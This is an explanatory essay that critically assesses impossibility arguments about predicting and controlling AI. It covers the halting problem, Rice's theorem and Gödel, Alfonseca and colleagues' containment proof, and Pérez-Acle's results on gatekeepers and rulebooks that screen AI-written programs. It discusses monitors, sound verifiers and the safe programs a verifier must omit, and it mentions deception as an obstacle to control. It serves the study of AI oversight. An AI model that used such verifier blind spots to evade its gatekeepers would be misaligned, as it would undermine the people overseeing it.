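# Impossibility arguments about predicting and controlling AI systems

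## What prediction and control mean, and what an impossibility proof shows

An impossibility argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is an argument that people can never gain some kind of knowledge of an AI system, or some kind of power over it, however much researchers learn. Writers have based such arguments on theorems about what one computer program can determine about another, on physics, and on claims about how machines that maintain and copy themselves would change over long periods. They all conclude that nobody will ever be able to say for certain what an advanced AI system will do, or to guarantee that it does no harm. Most are writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do, or superintelligence, a system far better than the best people in practically every field.

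Most safety research proceeds as if AI systems can be controlled. Yampolskiy (2022) objects in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that nobody has rigorously shown this, although computer scientists normally check whether a problem belongs to a class known to be unsolvable before they spend years on it.

Three positions recur. Some writers hold that control is categorically impossible. Yampolskiy argues that people can make advanced AI safer but never completely safe, and Ellen, in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, describes a research programme on limits that would apply to any AGI "using any method of causation". Others hold that the theorems do not apply to the systems people build. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, takes this view. A third group accepts that the limits are real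 but treats them as matters of degree. One commenter on the forum post *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable* replied to Ellen that such arguments show at best a practical difficulty, not a logical barrier.

### Four tasks

People who argue about "predicting" or "controlling" AI often have different tasks in mind, and a proof about one of them may leave the others untouched. At least four need separating:

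1. *Predicting exact behaviour*: stating in advance what the system will do, output by output.
2. *Deciding whether a property holds*: answering a yes-or-no question about its behaviour, such as whether it will ever delete a file that belongs to someone else.
3. *Constraining behaviour*: keeping what it does, or the effects of what it does, inside a chosen range.
4. *Understanding internal states*: knowing what happens inside it that produces the behaviour.

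A weak player cannot predict a strong Go program's next move but can still be nearly sure of losing to it. The coarse yes-or-no question of whether the program will win is easy to answer, even though exact prediction fails.

A thermostat can constrain a room's temperature without detailed prediction. It might turn a heater on when the room falls below 19 °C and off when the room passes 21 °C. Nobody has to forecast when someone will open a window or what the temperature will be at a given time. The room stays near that range because each departure from it triggers a correction. The designer does have to predict that the heater can warm the room faster than the winter air cools it, but for that they only need to predict which direction one quantity will change.

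This fits the definition of control in *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of limiting theorems. *Impossibility Results in AI* says that system A controls system B if A can influence B so as to reach A's target set of states. A doesn't have to forecast the path to those states, but it does need enough means of influence. The survey lists the law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems, which states that a controller can cancel only as much variety in disturbances as it has in its own responses. For example, a thermostat connected only to a heater cannot cool a room during a heatwave.

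The idea that a controller needs a model of what it controls usually comes from the good regulator theorem. According to the theorem, the simplest of the *optimal* regulators must behave like a simplified image of the controlled system. As Brcic and Yampolskiy note, this does not cover regulators that are merely good enough, as most thermostats are. Ellen adopts their definition of control but adds a stricter practical one, under which an engineer must detect, model and simulate an AGI's effects, compare them with a reference, and then correct them. A thermostat only detects and compares. Whether controlling an AGI would require the other steps depends on how narrow the safe range is and how fast the system could leave it. Unlike a room, a system that plans might also find a route to a bad outcome that its controller's measurements would miss.

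"Control" is ambiguous in another way. Brcic and Yampolskiy distinguish four kinds, in which the system carries out orders literally, applies common sense to them, infers what the person meant, or decides for itself what would be best for the person in the long run. An argument that literal obedience is dangerous does not show that the other three kinds are impossible.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) calls a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs prediction because it must let harmless actions through. Someone who cared only about preventing harm could lock the machine away without deciding which actions are harmful.

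### Determinism, computability and predictability

A computer program can follow fixed rules and still be unpredictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism as the condition that, given how things are at one time, natural law fixes how they go afterwards. Prediction depends on what some predictor can work out. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that could work out the whole future from every force and position in nature, but for humans and other finite agents, the entry concludes, determinism and prediction are "simply not logically connected at all". Neither implies the other, since nobody can reliably predict a single toss of a fair coin, yet the share of heads in a million tosses is easy to predict closely.

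Computability is a third notion. Its standard definition uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. The machine has a finite set of internal states and a tape of squares, each holding one symbol. At each step it reads one square, and the current state and the symbol read determine, according to a fixed table, which symbol it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. A function is computable if some such machine produces its values. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* stresses, the definition puts no limit on time or the length of the tape, so some functions are computable by definition but not in practice, because they would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

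Some machines that run forever are still perfectly predictable. Suppose a machine alternates between two states, writing 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and moves right each time. It never stops, but anyone can work out what it will write on the billionth square. Other programs are just as deterministic and almost as short, but nobody knows what they will do. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and Pérez-Acle lists the conjecture as still open in November 2026. Anyone can find the program's state after a million steps by running it that long, but nobody knows whether it will ever perform the forbidden action.

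Yampolskiy's passing remark that control of deterministic systems is "a much easier and theoretically solvable problem" is too broad. It may hold for small fixed machines, but every machine in the proof that follows is deterministic.

### The halting problem

A yes-or-no question about an infinite family of cases is decidable if some program answers it correctly, in finite time, for every case. The halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input, is undecidable. Turing worked with closely related questions, such as whether a machine will ever print a certain symbol. The modern proof takes four steps.

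1. Every program is a finite text, so one can list all programs and number them. A program can then receive a program's number as its input, including its own.
2. Suppose a checker *D* exists. Given the numbers *e* and *w*, it always finishes, and it outputs 1 if program *e* halts on input *w* and 0 if it does not.
3. Build a program *G* that does the opposite of what *D* predicts. On input *n*, it runs *D*(*n*, *n*). If the result is 1, *G* goes into an endless loop. If the result is 0, *G* stops.
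4. *G* is a program, so it has a number, *g*. Run it on *g*. If *D*(*g*, *g*) is 1, then *G* loops and *D* was wrong. If *D*(*g*, *g*) is 0, then *G* halts and *D* was wrong again. Hence no such *D* exists.

The proof is constructive. Given any checker *D* that always answers, it shows how to build a specific program *G* and an input for which *D*'s answer is false. *G* contains *D*, so a different checker may answer correctly about *G*, but the same construction produces another program on which that checker fails.

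If a program halts, running it long enough will confirm that it does, but no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never halts. If such a procedure existed, a user could decide the halting problem by alternating steps of the program and the procedure until either the program halted or the procedure confirmed that it never would.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, study a checker that can output "don't know". In the simplest version of their construction, a program is "well-behaved" if it always terminates. They consider a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the output is "well-behaved", and otherwise stops at once. A checker that never errs cannot output "well-behaved", because the program would then loop forever. The program therefore stops, which makes it well-behaved, so the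 only output left that isn't an error is "don't know". A checker can thus avoid every error only by leaving some cases unanswered. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other properties, including some that matter for safety.

They take it to show a gap between machine and human, because a person who trusts the checker can prove what the checker cannot. I think they read too much into a sound theorem.

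The person's proof depends on the assumption that the checker is accurate. A second program given that assumption could produce the same proof, and it would have its own blind spot.

In software verification, a sound verifier never approves a system that lacks the property being checked, though it may fail to approve some that have it. A complete verifier approves every system that has the property. No verifier that always finishes can be both sound and complete for halting across all programs.

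### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to almost any question about what programs compute. Each program computes a function from inputs to outputs, which is undefined on any input where the program never stops. Rice's theorem is that for any set *P* of these functions, if some programs compute a function in *P* and others do not, then no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's function is in *P*.

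The proof shows that a method for deciding membership in *P* would also decide halting. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), one of several recent works that use the theorem in impossibility arguments about AI verification, gives the standard version. Assume the function undefined on every input lies outside *P* (if it lies inside, swap *P* and its complement), and pick some function *q* inside *P*. Given a program *x* and an input *w*, write a new program that first runs *x* on *w* and, if that run finishes, computes *q* on its own input. If *x* halts on *w*, the new program computes *q*, which is in *P*. If *x* does not halt on *w*, the new program never outputs anything, so its function is outside *P*. Deciding whether the new program's function is in *P* therefore decides whether *x* halts on *w*.

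The theorem covers what a program computes, not its text, running time or inner mechanism. Anyone can check whether a program has more than a thousand lines by counting them, and whether it stops within a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps. Mechanism falls outside the theorem because two programs can compute the same function in quite different ways. Some questions about mechanism are still undecidable, since a direct argument from the halting problem shows that no program can decide in general whether a given line of code will ever execute.

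Writers on both sides of the AI debate state Rice's theorem too broadly. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine, which would include the number of its states. CSER, arguing against them, also writes as if it covered any property of a program. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes how Alfonseca and colleagues use the theorem and finds that it cannot in general settle whether a given trait of an arbitrary machine is decidable. Before applying the theorem to "harmful" or "aligned", one has to show that the word picks out a set of computable functions, but whether an output does harm may depend on who receives it.

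### The order of the quantifiers

Much of the disagreement depends on how claims use the words "every" and "some". Here, a method is a program that always gives an answer, and it works for a system if its answer about that system is correct. The claims below sound alike but differ greatly in strength.

| Claim | Logical form | Does the halting theorem prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| No method works for every system | For every method there is a system on which it fails | Yes, if "system" covers all programs with their inputs |
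| There is a system for which no method works | One and the same system defeats every method | No |
| No method works for this system | A named system defeats every method | No |
| No method works for any advanced system | Every system in a class defeats every method | No |

Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable, so no single system can defeat every method of answering one yes-or-no question about it. If the question is whether the Goldbach program will ever act, one trivial program always outputs "it will act", and another always outputs "it will never act". One of them is right, although nobody yet knows which.

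That reply may look like a trick, since people want a *justified* answer, not a lucky guess, but requiring a proof changes less than one might expect. For any proof system that proves no falsehoods and whose proofs a machine can check, some program runs forever without the system being able to prove that it does. Otherwise, a search through all the system's proofs would confirm every case of non-halting. But as before, the unprovable case depends on the system chosen, and a stronger system, with a suitable new axiom, may prove it.

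*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) shows how easily these claims are confused. It proposes teaching students that, by Rice's theorem, guarantees from automated code review or from the verification of "aligned" AI "can never be total". This is correct for a tool meant to give the right verdict on every program, but incorrect if a "total" guarantee means a proof that one particular system has one particular property on all its inputs. CSER's reply to Alfonseca and colleagues relies on this distinction. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves correctly explain that, under the halting theorem, not every program allows a prediction of whether it halts, which is different from no program allowing one.

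The categorical position requires the strongest claim in the table, so it needs premises beyond the halting theorem. Yampolskiy quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, and one counterexample refutes it. Yudkowsky also distinguishes two uses of "impossible", one for a mathematical proof from stated axioms and the other for "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims to prove impossibility in the mathematical sense.

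### Exact or approximate, worst case or typical

Brcic and Yampolskiy define an impossibility theorem as one showing that a problem has no solution *as described in the claim*. The halting theorem rules out a checker that accepts all programs, always answers and never errs. The theorem does not apply if any one of these requirements is dropped. Compilers, which translate source code into a form that machines can run, already drop the requirement to accept all programs. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) explains that many programming languages restrict how people may write programs so that the compiler can decide certain properties before the program runs.

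Another option is to tolerate mistakes. Alfonseca and colleagues grant that approximate solutions are possible, and conclude that people must at best accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero. This overlooks the sound verifier, which never approves an unsafe system but rejects some safe ones. How serious that drawback is depends on which safe systems it rejects, and the theorem does not show which those are. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude more carefully that deductive impossibility results of this kind rule out 100% guarantees of security.

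The theorems are also worst-case results, which show that hard instances exist but not how common they are. The halting theorem would still hold even if a checker were right about all but one in a billion of the programs engineers write. Pérez-Acle, who proves several such theorems about screening programs written by AI, gives no probability of harm and describes the obstruction as "adversarial rather than typical".

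Yampolskiy deliberately considers the worst case, as cryptographers do. He concentrates on a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, leaves average cases to later work, and agrees that a program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. This choice makes sense if something is selecting programs for their ability to get past the checker, because a low failure rate on ordinary programs then gives little protection. It is much less justified if the people who write the program want it to pass and can rewrite it until it does.

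## The argument from computability: no program can judge every program

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the halting theorem to the question of whether a superintelligence would cause harm. They assume a best case for safety, in which engineers have confined the system perfectly and experts test it before deciding whether to release it. Yampolskiy had argued in 2012 that nobody should ever release such a system. Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether the experts could correctly judge if it is harmful, and they prove that no general procedure will always give the right answer.

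### From halting to harm

Their model has a program *R* and an input *D*, which stands for the state of the world. The machine acts on the world according to the output *R*(*D*). They split containment into two functions:

- *Harm*(*R*, *D*) returns "true" if running *R* on *D* will harm humans, and "false" otherwise.
- *Control*(*R*, *D*) calls *Harm*. It disables the run if the result is "true" and allows it if the result is "false".

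*Control* is easy to write once *Harm* exists, so the proof concerns *Harm*. It uses another program, *HaltHarm*, which takes any Turing machine *T* and an input *I* for that machine. *HaltHarm* runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* halts, calls *HarmHumans*, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

1. Running *T* on *I* hurts nobody, because a Turing machine only writes on its own tape. *HaltHarm* therefore does harm exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
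2. Suppose some program computes *Harm* correctly for every program and every input. It is then correct for *HaltHarm* with the input (*T*, *I*).
3. Its result in that case is "true" exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
4. Anyone could then settle any case of the halting problem by calling *Harm*. Since no program can settle them all, no program computes *Harm*. No program computes *Control* either, because whether it disabled a run would reveal the value of *Harm*.

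Alfonseca and colleagues add that any solution would have to simulate *R*(*D*) in isolation, since the check itself must not hurt anyone. The proof doesn't need this claim, because the contradiction applies to every method a program could carry out, including reading the code. The claim also isn't true of checkers in general. Without running a program, a checker can tell that it will never call a harmful routine if it doesn't contain one.

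*HaltHarm* is a single two-step program, and only its input varies. The undecidability therefore holds even for one fixed program, provided that it runs whatever computation it receives as input and then acts on the result.

The definition of *Control* is a weaker point, because it must allow or disable the whole run in advance. Suppose a monitor instead lets *HaltHarm* run and blocks any call to *HarmHumans*. This prevents the harm if *T* halts and never interferes otherwise, without anyone having to predict whether *T* halts. Pérez-Acle lists monitors of this kind among the mechanisms already in use, and notes that they change the execution instead of judging the unmodified program.

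The monitor succeeds here only because the proof puts all harm into one labelled routine. In practice, an email to a chemist may be harmless or disastrous depending on what the chemist does next. Recognising such harm in time is the difficult part, and it would remain difficult even if the halting problem were decidable.

### From arbitrary programs to a superintelligence

The theorem is about all programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues add Assumption 2. Because the program and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex, they assume that *R* can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine from a description of it. They also assume that *D* includes every input such a machine can take, and that the language of *R* contains *HarmHumans*. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable.

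This assumption describes what the system can do, but the proof depends on what it does. A system may be able to run any program without giving those programs access to dangerous equipment. Imagine a factory computer with two parts. One runs any program a user types in and displays the result. The other moves a robot arm that could injure someone, but only along a fixed path behind a fence. The computer can simulate a universal Turing machine, and one of its operations could cause harm. It is still safe if the fence holds, and the proof of its safety is short, because nothing the first part computes reaches the arm.

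The conclusion would follow from the stronger assumption that, for every *T* and *I*, there is some state of the world in which *R* does harm exactly when *T* halts on *I*. A perfectly obedient agent would satisfy this assumption, because a user could tell it to run *T* on *I* and to erase a hospital's records if the program halts. An agent that always refused to erase the records would not satisfy the assumption through that request, no matter how many programs it could run. The theorem therefore applies to systems whose harmful actions can depend on the outcome of any computation a user gives them, and critics reply that designers need not build such systems.

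Alfonseca and colleagues support the assumption with Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and eraser who follows strict rules is in effect a universal machine. But if that were enough to make an agent's harmfulness undecidable, the harmfulness of ordinary people would be undecidable too. Employers and courts judge whether people are dangerous all the time, with imperfect results. The argument applies equally to humans and superintelligences, so any special difficulty in controlling a superintelligence must come from something else, such as its speed or ability to deceive.

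Alfonseca and colleagues accept approximate solutions with a small error rate. They also compare containment with verifying source code, which engineers do even though it, too, is incomputable in general. They observe that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence will be justified for superintelligence, because learning systems adapt, but they say computability theory can't settle the matter.

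They reject the common proposal to restrict the class of programs. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, whereas a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty would be written in a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input. The point about inputs has some force, since nobody can list every state of the world. But their claim about language has little force, because although a Turing-complete language allows unverifiable programs, people can also write verifiable ones in it, such as the two-state machine that alternates 0 and 1 forever.

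Their comparison with busy beavers gives a better sense of what undecidability means in practice. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and halts with the most symbols possible for its number of states. No single program can recognise busy beavers of every size. For any particular size some program can, but the programs needed grow more complex without limit as the number of states increases. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the best known five-state machine left 4,098 symbols after 47,176,870 steps, and no one had proved whether about 40 others ever halt. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the remaining five-state machines with a computer-checked proof.

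Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence with an arbitrarily large number of states would be harder to judge than a busy beaver. They may be right, but a large number of states doesn't by itself make a machine hard to judge. For example, it is easy to judge a machine that passes through each of its million states once and then stops.

### Unverifiability, Rice and Gödel

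According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Yampolskiy introduced "unverifiability" in 2017 as a broad, informal term for the impossibility of fully verifying mathematical proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents.

A regress supports the broad claim. Anyone who relies on a verifier has to trust that it works, and checking it takes another verifier, which also needs checking. This rules out absolute certainty, but it does so for everything people know by proof, including the halting theorem. The regress also doesn't establish how much doubt remains. A proof checker can be a short program that several groups write independently and compare, and the remaining doubt about the checker may be far smaller than the doubt about whether the specified property is the right one.

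Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of AGI Alignment* (June 2026) defines an alignment property as a set of functions of the kind that Rice's theorem covers, so no program can decide for every program whether it has that property.

So far the argument is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita then states as a corollary that evaluating any such property of "a Turing-complete AGI" is undecidable. This doesn't follow, because an AGI is a single program, while Rice's theorem is about the family of all programs, nearly all of which are nothing like an AGI.

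The following construction partly repairs the corollary. Suppose *A* is a safe AGI and *B* is an unsafe one. For any machine *T* and input *I*, there is a hybrid program that behaves exactly like *A* while it runs *T* on *I* in the background, and switches to behaving like *B* if *T* halts. The hybrid is safe exactly when *T* never halts on *I*. If such hybrids count as AGIs, then no program can separate the safe AGIs from the unsafe ones, and the objection that most programs are unlike any AI no longer applies. But the repaired argument assumes that a safe AGI exists, and it doesn't address whether the people who built *A* could prove that *A* is safe.

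Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because no program can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent. Recognising a particular machine's abilities is a much smaller task. If a system repeatedly solves problems that have defeated every expert, that is good evidence about that system, although no finite set of tests would correctly classify all possible machines.

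Gumbau Mezquita's other static argument concerns proofs. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent formal system is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and a machine can list its theorems, then some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted in it. Gumbau Mezquita argues that anyone reasoning about an AGI needs a system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. An AGI could then be safe even though the system cannot prove it. A verifier working inside the system must either miss some true guarantees or issue false certificates.

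His argument for this conclusion contains a mistake. He offers a choice between first-order and second-order logic. First-order logic has a complete method of proof, but he says it does not contain Peano arithmetic. Second-order logic can describe the whole numbers uniquely but has no complete method of proof. In its usual form, though, Peano arithmetic is a first-order theory, and Gödel's theorem applies to it directly.

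The conclusion follows without the dilemma. The halting theorem already implies that, for every suitable proof system, there is a machine that never halts but that the system cannot prove never halts. A program that simulates this machine and does harm only if the machine halts is safe, but the system cannot prove it safe. The verifier therefore misses some safe program, as every sound verifier must. Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that anybody wants to use the missed program.

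### From incompleteness to inevitable misalignment

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, draw a much larger conclusion. They hold that full alignment between AI and humans is mathematically impossible, so that people should expect misalignment and manage it by keeping many competing AI systems with different goals. Their argument from universality and incompleteness has four steps:

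1. An AGI must be computationally universal. Systems limited to something like Presburger arithmetic, which has addition of whole numbers but no multiplication, are predictable but too weak for general intelligence.
2. Let *M* be a universal AI operating within a formal framework *F*. By Gödel's theorem, some true sentences are unprovable in *F*.
3. As *M* explores problems, it will meet such sentences. It will then have to decide by rules of thumb or outside data, which may lead to unpredictable outcomes.
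4. Any attempt to constrain *M* introduces a larger framework *F*′, which is incomplete too. Hence no finite hierarchy of controls can guarantee full predictability or alignment.

The third step confuses what someone can prove with what a machine will do. A program could go through all possible proofs in Peano arithmetic, shortest first, and print each theorem it reaches. Peano arithmetic is incomplete, yet anyone who knows the order can work out the next line the program will print. It never prints a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove. Similarly, an AI might follow the rule "search for a proof for a million steps, and if none turns up, do nothing". Given an unprovable sentence, it does nothing, as its designer expected. An unprovable sentence makes an action hard to predict only if the action depends on whether the sentence is true, as the action of *HaltHarm* depends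 on whether *T* halts.

It is also unclear what it means for *M* to operate "within" *F*. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind current chatbots, does not derive its replies from a list of axioms. A safety proof depends on the framework its examiners use, and they can change that framework.

As for the fourth step, a constraint can hold even if the framework describing it leaves other questions open. Suppose engineers add a filter that cuts off every output at 100 characters. They can prove in *F*′ that no output will be longer than that, whatever *M* computes, even though infinitely many other sentences remain unprovable in *F*′.

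Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also give a reduction from the halting problem. They say an LLM agent *converges* if its output for every input settles towards a stable value as training or adaptation continues. They then describe an agent that simulates a Turing machine and whose outputs settle if and only if the machine halts, so no program can decide convergence for every such agent. They extend this to "any LLM AI agent", but the proof covers only a family that includes the agents they constructed. A model with frozen parameters and deterministic sampling always computes the same function, so it has already converged by their definition.

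Convergence is not alignment in any case. An agent could settle on harmful behaviour, or vary forever among harmless replies.

They infer from the same reduction that steering an AI's behaviour is also impossible. The halting problem is a counterexample, because anyone can make any program halt by stopping it after a thousand steps, even though no method can decide for every program whether it will halt.

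The experiments by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues fit poorly with their conclusion. Chatbots debated ten contentious questions, including euthanasia and the exploitation of natural resources. In a group of commercial models, a human tried to provoke the others into changing their positions. In a group of open models, which anyone can download and modify, two of the models did this instead. The researchers measured how far the meaning shifted between successive comments, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most shifts in the commercial group were below 0.4, while those in the open group ranged up to 1. The researchers attribute the commercial models' steadiness to guardrails built in by the developers. The groups faced different provocateurs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of guardrails. But if guardrails are the explanation, the developers had successfully steered those models.

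Diversity alone is not enough for the proposed remedy to work. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues reason that the probability of all agents turning harmful at once falls exponentially with their number if their goals are unrelated. With ten independent agents, each with a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and it rises with each agent added. Safety would therefore depend on whether the harmless agents could stop the harmful ones. Independence is also doubtful, since Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues suggest that shared biases in training data may explain why the models gave similar answers.

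### What watching can confirm

Pérez-Acle proves a narrower and more informative result about which verdicts can rest on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. In the setup, an AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper must judge from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper may also run a program privately for as long as it takes. Harm is defined as one labelled operation, which avoids disputes about what the word means.

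He calls a class of programs *confirmable* if some procedure eventually accepts every program in the class and never accepts one outside it. The procedure may run forever on programs outside the class. The class of programs that halt is confirmable, but the class of programs that never halt is not.

Pérez-Acle applies this to three rules. The safety rule forbids a program from ever performing a certain operation. The confidentiality rule requires the program to publish the same sequence of values whether a secret bit is 0 or 1. The response rule requires it to eventually answer every input.

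| Rule | Are violations confirmable? | Is compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Never reveal the secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every input | No | No |

If a program breaks the safety rule, running it long enough will show the forbidden operation. Anyone can then check the violation by running the program for the same number of steps.

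The same method proves every negative result. Given an arbitrary Turing machine and its input, we can write a program that belongs to the class in question exactly when that machine never halts on that input. A procedure that could confirm membership in the class could therefore confirm non-halting, which no procedure can do for every machine that never halts.

**Safety.** *HaltHarm* simulates the machine and performs the forbidden operation if the simulation halts. The program complies exactly when the machine never halts, so compliance is not confirmable.

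**Confidentiality.** In Pérez-Acle's model, an observer sees which values a program publishes and in what order, but not when. The observer also cannot tell a program that has stopped from one that is still working silently. In the argument about compliance, the program simulates a given machine and publishes the secret bit if the simulation halts, so it keeps the secret exactly when the machine never halts.

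For violations, the program publishes a 0 at once if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first simulates the machine and publishes a 0 only if the simulation halts. If the machine halts, the output is the same for both secrets. If the machine never halts, the program publishes a 0 for one secret and nothing for the other, which breaks the rule. Someone watching the silent run can never be sure that the program won't still publish a 0.

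**Response.** For compliance, the program receives a number *n* and simulates the machine for *n* steps. It loops forever if the machine halts within those steps and answers 0 otherwise, so it answers every input exactly when the machine never halts. For violations, the program ignores its input, simulates the machine, and answers only if the simulation halts, so it fails to answer exactly when the machine never halts.

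These results would be different with a deadline, because a missing answer would then count as evidence, though checking up to the deadline can take a lot of computation. Pérez-Acle also notes that how the confidentiality rule is classified depends on what the observer can see.

More generally, a class of programs defined by visible behaviour is confirmable only if each member eventually produces a finite record proving that it belongs, whatever it does afterwards. Such a record can show that a program has opened the safe, but not that it will never open the safe, because the next step might open it. Pérez-Acle concludes that people who write requirements should ask for something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed approval before it acts. Evidence can confirm compliance with that requirement, but this shows only that the approval came first, not that the approved action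 was safe, which is often what people cared about.

Each rule still has a short, exact definition in ordinary arithmetic. For two of the rules, no procedure can confirm every program that fits, and none can confirm every program that doesn't. For the safety rule, a procedure can do one of these but not the other.

### The safe program that a rulebook omits

No rulebook can cover exactly the safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows that some of the programs a rulebook leaves out are small enough that people could encounter them in practice.

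His rulebooks work through certificates, which are finite pieces of evidence such as proofs. A verifier *V* takes a program and a proposed certificate, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects. The rulebook covers a program if *V* accepts some certificate for it, and the rulebook is sound if it covers no unsafe program. Suppose *V* is *n* bits long. Then some safe program of about *n* bits is missing from the rulebook, and there is a recipe for writing it:

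1. Write a program *q* that goes through all possible certificates in order. For each one, *q* runs *V* to see whether it accepts that certificate for *q* itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs, guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way.
2. If *V* ever accepts, *q* performs the forbidden operation.
3. Suppose *V* accepts some certificate for *q*. The search will reach that certificate, and *q* will perform the forbidden operation. The rulebook then covers an unsafe program, so it is not sound.
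4. If the rulebook is sound, therefore, *V* accepts no certificate for *q*. The search goes on forever and *q* never performs the forbidden operation. It is safe, and the rulebook omits it.

*q* has this length because it contains the *n* bits of *V*, a search loop and the device that supplies *q*'s own code. The loop and the device have a fixed length, so their share of *q* is negligible only when *V* is long. Pérez-Acle built *q* for four simple verifiers of 64 to 409 characters, and the fixed part took up 938 to 949 characters. None of the verifiers certified its own *q*, and none of the four programs performed the forbidden operation within 100,000 steps.

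Adding *q* to the rulebook as a special case does not solve the problem, because the longer rulebook omits another program built in the same way. Every sound rulebook omits infinitely many safe programs. If it omitted only finitely many, adding them would produce a rulebook that covered exactly the safe programs, which is impossible.

The error is in the cautious direction. *q* is safe but does nothing useful, so a gatekeeper who rejects it loses nothing useful. If the same search were attached to a useful program, the rulebook would omit something people want, though the program's author could remove the search and resubmit it. Pérez-Acle's theorem puts an upper limit on the length of the shortest omitted program, but it does not estimate how many useful programs a good rulebook would omit.

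### A program whose safety is an open problem

Both *q* and *HaltHarm* exist to make a point about checkers, but the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture does not refer to any checker. For each even number *n*, it goes through the primes *p* up to half of *n* and tests whether *n* − *p* is also prime. If one works, as in 8 = 3 + 5, it moves on to the next even number. If none works, it does harm. Each round ends because there are only finitely many primes to try.

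The certificate for a violation would be an even number, and anyone could easily check that it is not the sum of two primes. No number of successful rounds can certify compliance. Pérez-Acle ran a version of the program with limits ranging from ten to a million steps, and it passed every test. The longest run examined every even number up to 2,000,004. To show that the test could catch a violation, he also ran a program based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million. It performed the forbidden operation at step 1,001.

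Mathematicians have checked the conjecture much further and found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. A computer that tested a billion even numbers a second would take more than 60 years to get that far, so on such a computer the program is certainly harmless for the first 60 years. There is also good reason, though not proof, to believe that it is harmless forever, because larger even numbers tend to have more ways of splitting into two primes. For example, 10 has two and 100 has six.

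*A Goldbach-Type Problem for the Unitary Möbius Function* (2026) also described the conjecture as unresolved in November 2026. Another paper from the same month, *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture* (2026), announces a proof. If other mathematicians find that proof correct, it will serve as the certificate the gatekeeper lacked.

AI has already settled whether a closely related program is safe. In September 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working with a user called Captain Sude, had proved a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture. The weaker version is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. Primes qualify because they have one prime factor, but so do some other numbers, such as 8 (2 × 2 × 2).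 Goldbach's conjecture therefore implies the weaker version, but not vice versa.

In 2024 the mathematician Alexander Mangerel proved the weaker version only for sufficiently large even numbers, and only by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Astra's proof needs neither restriction, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. If the harmful program is changed to look for numbers with an odd number of prime factors instead of primes, it will never do harm, and a gatekeeper can verify this by checking the Lean proof.

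No theorem rules out a similar certificate for the original program, which lacks one because mathematicians have not yet found or confirmed a proof. By contrast, the rulebook that omits *q* can never certify it and remain sound. Someone who has independently proved that rulebook sound can still certify *q* immediately.

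## The argument that a system can be known only by running it

Running the Goldbach program for a million steps shows what it does in those steps. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who began studying simple programs in the early 1980s, argues that for many systems there is no quicker way to find out. He calls such systems *computationally irreducible*. His claim differs from the halting theorem, which is about what a program will ever do. A system's state after a million steps can always be computed, but Wolfram argues that for an irreducible system this takes about as much computation as the system itself performs to reach that state.

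### A rule with a shortcut and a rule without one

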